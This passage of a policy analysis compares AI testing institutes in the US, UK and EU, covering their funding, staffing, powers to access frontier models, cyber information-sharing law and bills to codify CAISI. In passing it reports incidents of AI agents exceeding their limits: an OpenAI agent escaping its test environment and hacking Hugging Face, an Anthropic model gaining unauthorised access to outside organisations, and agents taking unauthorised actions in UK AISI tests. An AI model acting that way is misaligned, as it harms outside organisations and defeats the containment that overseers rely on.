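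UK AISI has 5.9 times as much money as CAISI and at least three times as many staff, which suggests that it has up to twice as much money per member of staff. It therefore has more to spend on computing, grants and pay, as well as more people.

### Leadership and pay at UK AISI

The British institute has also changed directors, but with less drama. Oliver Ilott, a civil servant, led it at first, and Adam Beaumont, a former GCHQ official, took over as interim director in 2025. By November 2026 the institute had two directors, who wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). One of them, Henry de Zoete, had been Rishi Sunak's AI adviser. A former aide to a Conservative prime minister is thus helping to run the institute under a Labour government, whereas in Washington an appointment apparently ended because of where the appointee had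 previously worked.

Jade Leung's move was probably a greater loss of technical experience. She gave up her full-time posts as chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's AI adviser at the end of September for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She remained the institute's vice-chair and became security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford University. Less than two weeks later, the White House reversed its request that American developers withhold new models from the institute. The institute's access evidently did not depend on Leung working there full time, but this is weak evidence about trust because the White House made the decision and she was still involved.

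Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite paying less than the private sector. In 2025 it advertised technical jobs at roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, including an allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. Senior researchers at frontier developers can earn several times that. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also cite a Civil Service Commission article about urgent, specialist recruitment, which suggests that the institute could hire more quickly than most government departments.

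People have moved from developers to the institute. Leung previously led OpenAI's governance team, and the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, has led teams at developers. Movement in the other direction is much harder to measure, because there is no public count of testers who have left for a developer. The public may gain something from such departures if former testers improve companies' own evaluations, but the institute would have to replace them.

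### What legal basis explains, and what it does not

Political support explains better than legal status why UK AISI has so much more money and staff than its American counterpart. Conservative ministers funded the British institute generously and Labour ministers continued to fund it, while Congress held the American appropriation at $10 million under both parties. The lack of a statute cannot explain the difference, because neither institute has one.

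Pay is a problem for both institutes. Kratsios told a House hearing in July that the government struggles to recruit evaluators who could easily earn more in the private sector, FedScoop reports. The two institutes have similar salary ceilings, so these do not obviously explain the gap between them. Most federal employees could earn no more than $195,200 in 2025, and the top British salary of about £145,000 converts to roughly $193,000. CAISI could still find recruitment harder, because this pay may compete better with private salaries in London than in San Francisco. Its more immediate limit is how many people it can afford to employ.

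Hiring rules such as probation explain some of the risk to staff. Legislation can restrict expertise as well as protect it. The bill to codify CAISI capped the number of "critical technical experts" the institute could hire. Representative Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, proposed an amendment to remove the cap but then withdrew it.

Political hostility to Anthropic best explains Burns's removal. A statute would have prevented the removal only if it had also limited who could dismiss the director and on what grounds, and the Supreme Court's decision on the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau suggests that such limits may not survive a court challenge. A statute might have done more to hinder the October plan. If it had placed the centre's leaders in the Commerce Department and specified whom they reported to, the White House would have found it harder to take over their supervision informally.

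NIST's own statute probably helped keep CAISI stable. When Fall left, the director of NIST, a permanent agency, could take over at once, and the centre's testers still had an employer.

Legal fragility may also discourage recruits. Transformer argues that codification would bring stability and "might help it attract more talent". This is plausible for someone who would have to give up company shares and move to Washington, but UK AISI recruited more than 100 specialists without a statute. Reliable funding and powerful supporters may reassure applicants just as well while they last.

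One earlier prediction was that if fragility drives people out, resignations should follow legal and political shocks. Among the American directors, Kelly's departure and Burns's removal fit that pattern, but Fall's reasons for leaving are unknown. There are too few data to say whether the pattern holds for the testers, whose skills matter more to developers.

### The turnover data that would settle it

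Neither institute appears to publish regular figures on how many technical staff join and leave. A stable headcount can hide turnover, because a team of 30 that replaces ten testers stays the same size but loses a third of its experience. Outsiders would need monthly figures for each role, with length of service, clearance status and reason for leaving, to judge whether the institutes kept their expertise through the events of 2025 and 2026.

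They would also need a normal departure rate for comparison. Kratsios wants experts to come to CAISI for "tours of duty". If those lasted two years, about half the team would leave every year without any political shock, or 15 people in a team of 30. If 18 people left in the year after an election, the extra three departures could easily be due to chance.

Records of where staff go after leaving would help separate the effect of industry salaries from that of political pressure. Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* followed 27 former federal chief AI officers and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers instead of redirecting them. They were senior AI leaders across government, not specialists in testing unreleased models, so the result may not apply to evaluators. A similar study of former evaluators would be small, but it could show whether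 they left after a renaming, after a director's removal or after an offer from a developer.

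## What happens when the law on sharing is stronger or lapses

The US and UK institutes have never had a statutory basis, so nobody can compare their access to models before and after gaining one. The closest evidence comes from three other arrangements. The EU AI Office can compel developers to provide access to models, yet the EU got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 about three months after other partners, through a different agency and apparently by negotiation. In the United States, a law that shields companies when they share data on cyberattacks has lapsed twice since September 2025, with little visible change in sharing. Companies say they cut back on sharing much more sharply when the government abolished a council that let them meet officials in private.

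### The EU AI Office's powers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office inside one of its departments by a decision of January 2024, much as a British minister's decision created UK AISI. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, came into force that August and gave the office its tasks. Under the Act, every reference to the office counts as a reference to the Commission. The Commission could rename or reorganise the office, but it would keep the powers until the EU's legislators amended the Act.

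Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models through its AI Office, as Martino Lena (2026) explains in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information from a developer. Under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself, or appoint outside experts to do so, if the documents do not settle whether the developer is complying or to investigate a serious EU-wide risk. For these evaluations it can require access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. Article 93 lets it request corrective measures, up to withdrawal of the model from the market. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. UK AISI and CAISI lack these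 powers, which form the upper layers of Braithwaite's pyramid.

The powers are less certain before a model's release, which is when the US and UK institutes most want access. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the EU market, so a developer could argue that the office has no right to access an unreleased model. It could argue the same about a model it supplies only to American organisations.

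Martino Lena adds that even with access, developers would still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and nothing would compel them to disclose that they had made those decisions. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier developers, which suggests that at least one government considers the existing arrangements inadequate.

### How the EU got access to Mythos

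The Commission began asking for Mythos in April 2026, when Anthropic announced the first version, Mythos Preview. By May it had received "extensive information" about the model's risks but not the model itself, according to the Miami Herald. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic but had not yet used its power to designate models as posing systemic risks (The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission access to a new model. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if it needed it, IAPP reports.

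At the end of May, Anthropic made its offer to a different body, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA. It invited ENISA to join Project Glasswing, which lets important organisations test Mythos before a wider release, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Agence Europe reported that the two sides then had to agree on how the European side would keep the access secure.

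On 12 June the US government's order cut off Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, called this the "kill switch" Europeans had feared. On 1 July the Commission confirmed that ENISA still had no effective access (MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026)). ENISA had the model by 10 September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)). OpenAI had already given the agency its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

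| Model | UK AISI's access | EU access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Tested that month | Information about risks, but no model by May |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Before release | ENISA, about three months after release |
| GPT-6 Astra, about the end of August 2026 | Before release | ENISA, by 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | None before release | None announced |

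By the time ENISA was testing Mythos 5, Anthropic had already launched the model's successor. The Commission has said only that ENISA is testing Mythos 5. The depth of ENISA's access is not public, so outsiders cannot compare it with the inside access OpenAI has given UK AISI. ENISA's job is to help Europe defend its networks, so it may need no more access than the other defenders in Project Glasswing receive.

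ENISA's permanent statute did not put it ahead of UK AISI. ENISA dates from 2004 and has had a permanent mandate in EU law since 2019, whereas a minister could close UK AISI by announcement. But UK AISI had been testing Anthropic's models since 2024, and the American order blocked foreign access for part of June. American policy and Anthropic's familiarity with UK AISI could easily have outweighed any advantage ENISA gained from its legal basis.

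The prospect of compulsion may have helped the Commission get access. ENISA got the model within six weeks of the AI Office's enforcement powers taking effect, and Regnier had linked access to those powers in advance. But Anthropic had made its offer two months before the powers began. The Commission announced no formal demand, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement". OpenAI faced the same law and offered access sooner, so the law alone cannot explain either company's timing.

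### What the AI Office has demanded

The AI Office used its new position more openly in October. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The requests followed two incidents during the summer. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

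Both companies had already volunteered documents that the office judged insufficient. A body with only voluntary agreements could have asked again but could not have threatened a fine. The companies' replies are not public, so it is too early to say how much more the office learned. Legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents.

The requests concerned events that had already happened. American cybersecurity law is similar. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring certain organisations to report cyber incidents and ransom payments to the government, but it left the sharing of early warnings voluntary. A legislature can define an incident and require a report on it fairly easily, but it is harder to require a developer to hand over an unfinished model, because only the developer knows when the model is ready to test and which version is worth testing.

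### A legal shield that lapsed twice

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 encourages American companies to share signs of a cyberattack, such as a malicious website or a new hacking technique. Sharing is voluntary, but the act reduces the legal risk for companies that do it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), these companies get protection from lawsuits and from antitrust law, and the information they share is exempt from federal and state disclosure requirements.

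Congress enacted these provisions for ten years, and they expired on 30 September 2025, just before a government shutdown. The law that reopened the government on 12 November revived them until 30 January 2026 (Inside Privacy). They then expired again for a few days, until President Trump signed another extension on 3 February (Orrick, *U.S. Congress reauthorizes cybersecurity information-sharing framework in omnibus bill*, 2026). A further stopgap moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

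A longer renewal has support from both parties. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the committee responsible, who wants to add a ban on government attempts to restrict speech on social media. In November, 35 industry groups asked Congress to extend the protections to 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026).

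Most of the alarming claims about the lapse were forecasts. In March 2025, business groups told Congress they feared sharing would drop (CyberScoop's *Trade groups worry information sharing will worsen without critical infrastructure panel*). The Congressional Research Service wrote that companies might become less willing to share, and that the market for some cybersecurity services "may collapse". Experts quoted in eSecurity Planet's *CISA 2015 Lapse Leaves US Cybersecurity Exposed* expected little effect at first, but a significant reduction in sharing if the lapse lasted weeks or months.

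The first lapse did last six weeks, but the observed effects were much milder. Computer Weekly judged that the effect on sharing appeared limited, though it gave no figures. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, told Roll Call in October 2026 that he had not seen "too much change". No official count of sharing during the lapses appears to be public.

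Daniel did think the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. If the same is true of AI testing, legal uncertainty would affect a developer that had never built secure access more than OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have it. This is one person's impression, but if he is right, a survey of existing partners would miss the organisations that never started sharing.

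The lapses also put only mild pressure on companies to stop sharing. Expiry did not make sharing illegal, and information companies had already shared kept its protection, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) pointed out. The agency that ran the government's automated sharing system had no plans to close it, according to GovCIO Media's *Shutdown Turns Focus to Cyber Information-Sharing Law*. Companies had good reason to expect a renewal, and the February extension applied retroactively to the original expiry date (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*), so it covered sharing during the gap.

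The largest measured fall in sharing happened while the law was fully in force. The number of participants in the automated system fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, and the number of threat indicators shared fell by 93 per cent, according to an inspector general's audit reported by The Record. The agency partly blamed a federal partner that had stopped sharing because of security concerns, while the auditors blamed the agency's failure to recruit and keep contributors (FedScoop). Most of the system's data comes from government agencies, so the 93 per cent fall is a poor measure of how much less companies shared. Still, legal protection was not enough to keep participants in a poorly promoted system.

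### The end of private meetings

The Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) brought federal officials together with companies that run power, water, telecommunications and other essential services. The Department of Homeland Security created it in 2006 because companies were reluctant to tell the government about their weak points. The founding notice (Federal Register, 2006) attributes part of that reluctance to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which generally requires groups that advise the government to meet in public and release their papers. The law has exceptions, but many people thought relying on them carried a serious risk of litigation.

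The Homeland Security Act of 2002 let the Secretary of Homeland Security exempt a committee from the open-meetings law, and the Secretary did so for CIPAC. CIPAC's protection therefore depended on the Secretary's decision as well as the statute.

It was also narrower than many companies seem to have believed. According to CISA (2024), the agency that managed CIPAC, the public could still request its records under freedom of information law, subject to the usual exemptions. Officials and companies needed CIPAC only when working towards joint advice, not when meeting just to pass on information. In its explanation, CISA does not mention protection from lawsuits.

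In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) abolished CIPAC and seven other bodies, including its AI Safety and Security Board. The department's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) was signed on 10 March, but the termination took effect from 7 March. Companies felt "blindsided", according to CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity*.

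Cybersecurity Dive later interviewed 14 representatives of the healthcare, water, energy and telecommunications sectors, most of them anonymously. They said companies had greatly reduced their sensitive conversations with the government. The oil and gas industry was refusing to share the results of its cyber working groups and had cancelled its spring meeting with officials. Telecommunications companies, still dealing with the Salt Typhoon intrusion, had paused research on AI-based threat intelligence and frozen a project with the NSA on attacks by foreign states. A joint task force on technology supply chains had effectively stopped work.

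These reports describe what companies had stopped doing, so they are stronger evidence than the forecasts about the 2015 law. But they come from people who wanted CIPAC back, and nobody measured the volume of sharing. The government was also losing the officials whom companies knew. CISA had pushed out about a third of its 3,300 staff, although Congress had created the agency by statute in 2018. Errol Weiss, the chief security officer of a healthcare information-sharing group, said that he would drop everything for a call from a CISA official who had worked with him on an incident, but that such relationships would not survive a change of staff.

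The oil and gas industry's refusal is the best evidence that legal protection mattered in its own right. A representative said the industry would withhold its work "until we are assured that we have those [CIPAC] protections". The refusal may partly have been a bargaining position. A source quoted in Friedman's *CISA considers options to rework critical infrastructure partnership structure* (2025) said that, within days of CIPAC's end, CISA had told companies it planned to get the same authorities under another name. Companies therefore had a reason to wait for the replacement, and withholding their work could also speed it up.

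Replacing CIPAC took nearly sixteen months. On 1 July 2026 DHS was due to publish the notice creating ANCHOR-CI, a similar set of councils with the same kind of exemption from the open-meetings law. Smart Cities Dive reports that industry representatives were uneasy because ANCHOR-CI lacked the liability protections they remembered from CIPAC. Neither CIPAC's founding notice nor CISA's later explanation mentions such protections, so companies may have been thinking of the 2015 law or of informal assurances. What companies' lawyers believe about the risk could affect what the companies share, even if the lawyers are wrong.

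ANCHOR-CI will last two years unless the department renews it, and one industry representative objected to this limit. But the 2002 act sets the same limit for any committee created under that section, so CIPAC also needed regular renewals. It is not yet public whether companies have resumed the conversations they stopped in 2025.

### Permanence, compulsion and protection

A bill to strengthen CAISI or UK AISI could make the body harder to close, let it require developers to provide models, or protect what developers share. The American and European cases combine these differently.

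| Arrangement | How permanent | Power to compel | Legal protection for sharing | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Its powers need new legislation to remove | Yes, since August 2026 | The Act requires secrecy for trade secrets | Requests for more information after the first documents fell short |
| ENISA | Permanent EU mandate | None over models | Set by agreement, with terms not public | Mythos 5 about three months after release |
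| 2015 information-sharing law | Short extensions since 2025 | None | Strong, but interrupted twice | Little change among existing sharers; newcomers possibly deterred |
| CIPAC | Secretary's decision, renewed regularly | None | Private meetings | Sharp cutbacks reported after it closed |

CIPAC is the most informative of these cases about permanence. A Secretary could abolish it at any time, yet companies took part for nearly two decades, through four changes of party in the White House. The council's weak legal basis did not stop them from building close partnerships with the government. It hurt them in the end because the protection rested on the same decision as the council itself, so a Secretary who closed the council also removed the protection.

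Developers that work with CAISI are less exposed in this respect, because most of the law that protects their secrets would remain in force if the centre closed. The open-meetings law should not apply to a single developer that gives testers a model, because one developer is not an advisory committee. A standing group of developers that advised CAISI on how to test models might need an exemption from that law, like CIPAC's. The centre's closure could, however, end the terms in its unpublished agreements, such as any promise about who may see a developer's information or when the government may publish results.

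The European case supports compulsion less than the AI Act's text might suggest. The AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026, and it began by requesting information rather than testing a model. UK AISI has so far received more models, and received them earlier, with developers' consent. A fairer test will come when a developer refuses to give the AI Office a model clearly sold in Europe, because the office will then have to decide whether to impose a fine.

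### Why an unreleased model is harder to share than threat data

A threat indicator is a small piece of information about somebody else's attack. Once a company has joined an automated system, it can send thousands of indicators with almost no extra work, and losing control of one rarely does it much harm. Each indicator becomes more useful as more companies see it, which is why the 2015 law protects sharing between companies as well as with the government. An unreleased frontier model, by contrast, is one of its developer's most valuable products, and the developer would not want competitors to see it at all. Each new round of deep access can also take a lot of work. However, the developer keeps more control afterwards, because it can switch off a model that testers reach through its own interface, while a company cannot take back an indicator it has sent.

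A company that shares threat data worries mainly about lawsuits, antitrust investigations and disclosure, while a developer that shares a model may worry more that officials will delay its launch, as they did with GPT-5.6, or that a damaging result will leak. Antitrust protection would do little for a developer that deals only with the government. Sharing a model is more like the discussions under CIPAC than like sharing threat indicators, because companies in those discussions were revealing weaknesses in their own systems.

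Protection from lawsuits could still help in one situation, where a government test report could become evidence against the developer. If testers tell a developer about a dangerous flaw and it releases the model anyway, someone harmed by the model could use the report to argue that the developer knew about the flaw. This protection would make the developer more willing to invite such reports, but it could also weaken the developer's reason to fix the flaws they describe. A legislature could limit that problem by protecting only developers that act on the findings.

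Updating the 2015 law would not provide this kind of protection by itself. Daniel told Roll Call that the law's definitions arguably cover much of what companies need to share about AI, but that Congress should add newer threats such as distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers to copy its abilities. That change would protect a developer that warns the government about an attack on its model, but not one that hands over its model for testing.

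## Proposals to write the institutes into law

The American bills that would codify CAISI would leave its testing voluntary, and none would stop a Commerce Secretary from dismissing its director. The best-developed bill to compel developers would rely on private auditors. In Britain, ministers promised a law on frontier models in 2024, but testing was still voluntary in August 2026.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they want

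OpenAI made the most explicit request for a statute in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which it published on the day Trump signed Order 14409. It wants Congress to establish CAISI "as a permanent institution with clear statutory authorities", with a director who reports to a cabinet member. Once the centre has enough expertise, OpenAI wants the law to require that the most capable models go through its tests before public release. The centre could recommend changes but not block a launch. If it missed a legal deadline for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress could therefore in effect excuse developers from the test by keeping the centre's appropriations low.

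The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects in its *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the proposal doesn't define key terms and leaves its binding force to be decided later. OpenAI also wants the federal law to override state laws on the same risks. It makes a similar case in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, where it describes CAISI as a source of "durable federal capacity". A company that mainly wanted relief from state rules might support a permanent CAISI to get it, even if permanence made no difference to what the company shared.

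Anthropic's position has changed more. Its *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) called for a law requiring developers to engage independent evaluators, and for some way to "block or deter" dangerous releases. It listed several options for doing so but did not name CAISI as the responsible agency. Anthropic has separately called for "well-funded teams inside" NIST.

In October, Politico made public a draft bill that Anthropic had shown privately to members of Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and officials would have had to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent before they could stop a model. This was one of the most restrictive options for the government that Anthropic had listed in June. The company promised to rewrite the part on overriding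 state laws.

A month later Dario Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for much more: compulsory risk assessments and outside tests, evaluators stationed inside developers, and government power to stop risky training. The powers Anthropic had suggested in June could stop the release and use of dangerous models, but not their training.

Such statements are weaker evidence than conduct. Both companies were already sharing models without a statute, so their support for a law does not show that they would share more under one. Lobbying is conduct, but little of it is public. Newsquawk, a financial news service, ran a headline citing a Punchbowl report that Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had nearly agreed on a bill about advanced AI when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. It is unclear from the headline whether Anthropic wanted a stronger or weaker bill.

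### The American bills and their progress

Three of the six main proposals come from Representative Obernolte. The AI Security and Innovation Act would codify CAISI under a slightly different name, and its text is in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026). The much longer *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Obernolte wrote with the Democrat Lori Trahan, would also have the centre license private auditors. In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would give the licensing job to a new official instead. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Trahan's office does not mention CAISI.

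Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*, which would write CAISI into law mainly as a body that helps develop voluntary standards.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Future of AI Innovation Act | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence | CAISI in statute for 5 years | CAISI in statute, with no end date in that section | CAISI in statute for 3 years | New Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
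| Money | $20 million a year authorised | No sum in the section on CAISI | $100 million a year authorised, plus fees | No sum in the summary |
| Power to compel | None | None | Developers must publish safety plans and report incidents | The same, plus access for private auditors and emergency orders |
| Confidentiality | No publication without the company's consent; no use in regulating it | Only the company and CAISI may see confidential material | As in the AI Security and Innovation Act | Companies may redact sensitive parts of what they publish |
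| Latest reported step | Unanimous committee vote, June 2026 | Sent to committee, February 2026 | Draft, June 2026 | Sent to committees, July 2026 |

The other two proposals include mandatory requirements. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. It would set up an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy and bar developers from deploying their most advanced systems unless they took part. Hawley called it "pretty modest", as quoted in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the American AI Security Act, introduced on 18 September 2026, also contains a mandatory requirement.

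LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records no action on that bill after the House sent it to two committees on 23 July. Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted a committee vote in September and new language on containing models, after an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that some House Democrats wanted the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers had passed AI safeguards. Any of these bills not enacted before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

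### How permanent a codified CAISI would be

Both House proposals to codify CAISI contain a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless Congress extends it. CAISI would probably continue after that date, because the Commerce Department has run it without a statute before, but it would again lack a basis in statute, as it does now.

A deadline could still affect what developers share. In the earlier worked example, secure access costs the developer 25 to build and brings in 10 a year. Suppose the developer expects the centre to close at the deadline. The gains are worth about 41 with five years left and about 27 with three, so it builds the access in both cases. With two years left, they are worth only 19, and a developer that had not yet built the access would wait for Congress to extend the law. Under the Great American draft, the two-year mark would come a year after enactment.

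A body with a fixed term can also be worth less than one with an uncertain term. In the same example, a body with no guaranteed term but only a 5 per cent yearly risk of closure is worth about 69. The sunset would therefore do most harm if developers took it as a sign that Congress meant the centre to be temporary.

The House bill would keep the centre in NIST but let the Commerce Secretary study whether to move it. The Great American draft would require the Secretary to establish the centre but does not place it in NIST, which the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) describes as a relocation. A move might bring the director closer to the Secretary, as OpenAI wants, but it would take the centre out of an older agency whose protection probably helped keep it stable when Chris Fall resigned.

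### Money and staff

The House bill would authorise $20 million a year, twice the maximum that Congress appropriated for 2026. Appropriators could still provide only half of that, or nothing, as they did with the Office of Technology Assessment. Roll Call reports that the committee's chairman, Brian Babin, favoured a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because the right amount was still unclear.

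The Great American draft authorises $100 million a year, but the money would have to pay for much more than testing. The draft gives the centre 27 duties, including advising on how to fight fraud and listing occupations that need more training. The same money would also cover the supervision of private auditors.

That draft has the strongest protection against budget cuts. The centre could charge fees to auditors and large developers, keep them in its own fund and spend them without a yearly vote in Congress. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has a similar protection, but it did not help when the bureau's acting head declined to request the money. Under the draft, the centre's director "may" collect fees, so a director could also decline to collect them. The fees would make the centre partly dependent on the companies it tests, although the director would set the fees by a formal rule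 and could not negotiate them with each company.

The House bill would let the Secretary pay technical experts up to the vice president's salary, which is well above the ordinary federal ceiling. It would also cap appointments "under this subsection" at 15. The heading suggests that the cap covers only those experts, but the same subsection contains the general power to appoint staff, so a hostile official could try to apply the cap to the whole centre. The Great American draft has no such cap and would delete a similar one from NIST's existing law.

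### What the bills would do for companies' secrets

The three proposals to codify CAISI would improve on current law most clearly in confidentiality. All three would exempt information that companies supply from freedom of information requests, so the centre would not have to rely on the general exemption for commercial information.

The House bill would also bar federal, state and local governments from using that information to regulate the company's related activities. This addresses developers' fear that officials will use their disclosures against them, but the wording is broad. A company that told CAISI about a flaw could argue that no regulator may act on it, even a regulator that found it independently. The 2023 draft law on the Cyber Safety Review Board was narrower. It protected only information that the government obtained solely through a company's voluntary disclosures.

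The confidentiality clause in the Great American draft uses nearly the same wording, and it seems to conflict with another of the centre's duties. The centre would receive audit reports and refer possible violations to the Attorney General, but the clause could prevent the government from using the information in those reports.

Under the Senate bill, only the company and the centre could see material that the company had marked confidential. No other proposal does as much to stop a developer's secrets from passing to another department, which is where current law is weakest. The restriction would also rule out some of CAISI's current testing, because evaluators from across government take part and could hardly do so without seeing confidential material.

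All these clauses cover what a company supplies but not clearly what testers discover themselves, so a developer would still need an agreement about publishing results.

### Who would examine the models

None of the three texts would let CAISI demand access to a model. The House bill requires the director to set up a process for voluntary agreements and denies the director any power to make or enforce rules. The Great American draft would require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, with fines of up to $1 million a day, but CAISI would still need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

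The FRONTIER Act would compel developers to give access to private organisations rather than a government institute. It would require developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years to retain a licensed auditor with access to their unredacted records "at any time". An auditor that judged that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model provisionally for up to 45 days, or for a renewable 90 days after a formal finding. The developer could challenge the order in court.

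CAISI could lose influence under this system because the auditors would have a legal right of access to the largest developers, while the government's own testers would still have to ask. The new Under Secretary would also start with little support. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single line among the definitions creates the post, but its holder would have to write several sets of rules, three of them within 180 days.

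### Weaknesses the bills would leave in place

CAISI's recent troubles offer a practical test of the bills, because its main setbacks in 2026 did not involve closure.

| Weakness | What a bill would change | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Low appropriations | Higher authorised sums; fees in the Great American draft | Congress could still provide less, and the director could decline to charge fees |
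| Removal of the director | The House bill requires suitable experience | The Secretary could still dismiss the director for any lawful reason |
| A halt to publications | The House bill lets the director decide what to publish | The director would have no duty to publish, and the Secretary could appoint someone more compliant |
| White House decisions made without CAISI | Both House texts give the director a place in White House discussions of AI policy | No one would have to follow the centre's advice, and the NSA's separate role would continue |
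| Sudden restrictions on a model | The FRONTIER Act sets a procedure and allows appeals | Officials could act on other grounds, such as export controls |
| A developer's refusal | The FRONTIER Act gives auditors access | CAISI would still need consent |

Collin Burns was removed after four days as director, and removing him would have been just as easy under the House bill. Under the bill, the Secretary would appoint the director through an under secretary, with no set term or grounds for dismissal. In American law, the power to appoint an official normally includes the power to remove them unless Congress provides otherwise.

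The promise of a place in White House discussions is more useful. If it had been law in June 2026, CAISI's director could have insisted on attending interagency meetings about GPT-5.6 and sent the centre's findings straight to the National Security Council. But the clause covers only a "process" that the president's office convenes. The Commerce Department sent the order restricting Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and even under the clause it could have sent another like it without consulting its own testers.

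The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a rule might have forced the government to give its reasons for the June restrictions, but a department could avoid the limit by describing the danger as foreign access to sensitive technology.

The committee's revisions to the House bill gave the White House some influence over which systems the centre covers. The 16 June version, the House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would have let the Commerce Department alone define those systems. The 22 June text requires the department to coordinate with the White House science office, the Director of National Intelligence and others. The department would still have to publish the definition, whereas the benchmark under Order 14409 is secret.

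### Britain's postponed bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. That November, Peter Kyle told a *Financial Times* conference that legislation the following year would make developers' voluntary agreements legally binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which would give it more independence from ministers.

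Neither followed on that timetable. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed the bill to stay aligned with the Trump administration, and in June 2025 that they were planning a wider bill, also covering copyright, that was at least a year away. In August 2026, after AI agents had taken unauthorised actions in UK AISI's tests, the AI minister refused to rule out making testing a legal requirement.

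The refusal left a law possible as a threat, but after two years of delay a developer could reasonably doubt that one would pass. The plan to make existing agreements binding could also lead companies to promise less, because they would expect a court to enforce their promises. The published British memoranda are already vague about access. Arm's-length status would avoid that problem and make the institute more like the bodies in Greasley and Hanretty's study, whose risk of closure did not rise when the governing party changed.

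### What a law should require

The case for writing CAISI into law while keeping its tests voluntary is mostly practical. Developers are already cooperating, members of both parties voted for the House bill, and a statute would give officials a reason to keep the centre going after the next election. It would also strengthen protection for companies' secrets without making engineers wary of the testers. But the centre would have no access when a developer refused, which may be when a test matters most. Anthropic was free to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the British institute, and under the House bill it could also withhold a model from the American one. Congress might also pass a modest bill and then take no further action.

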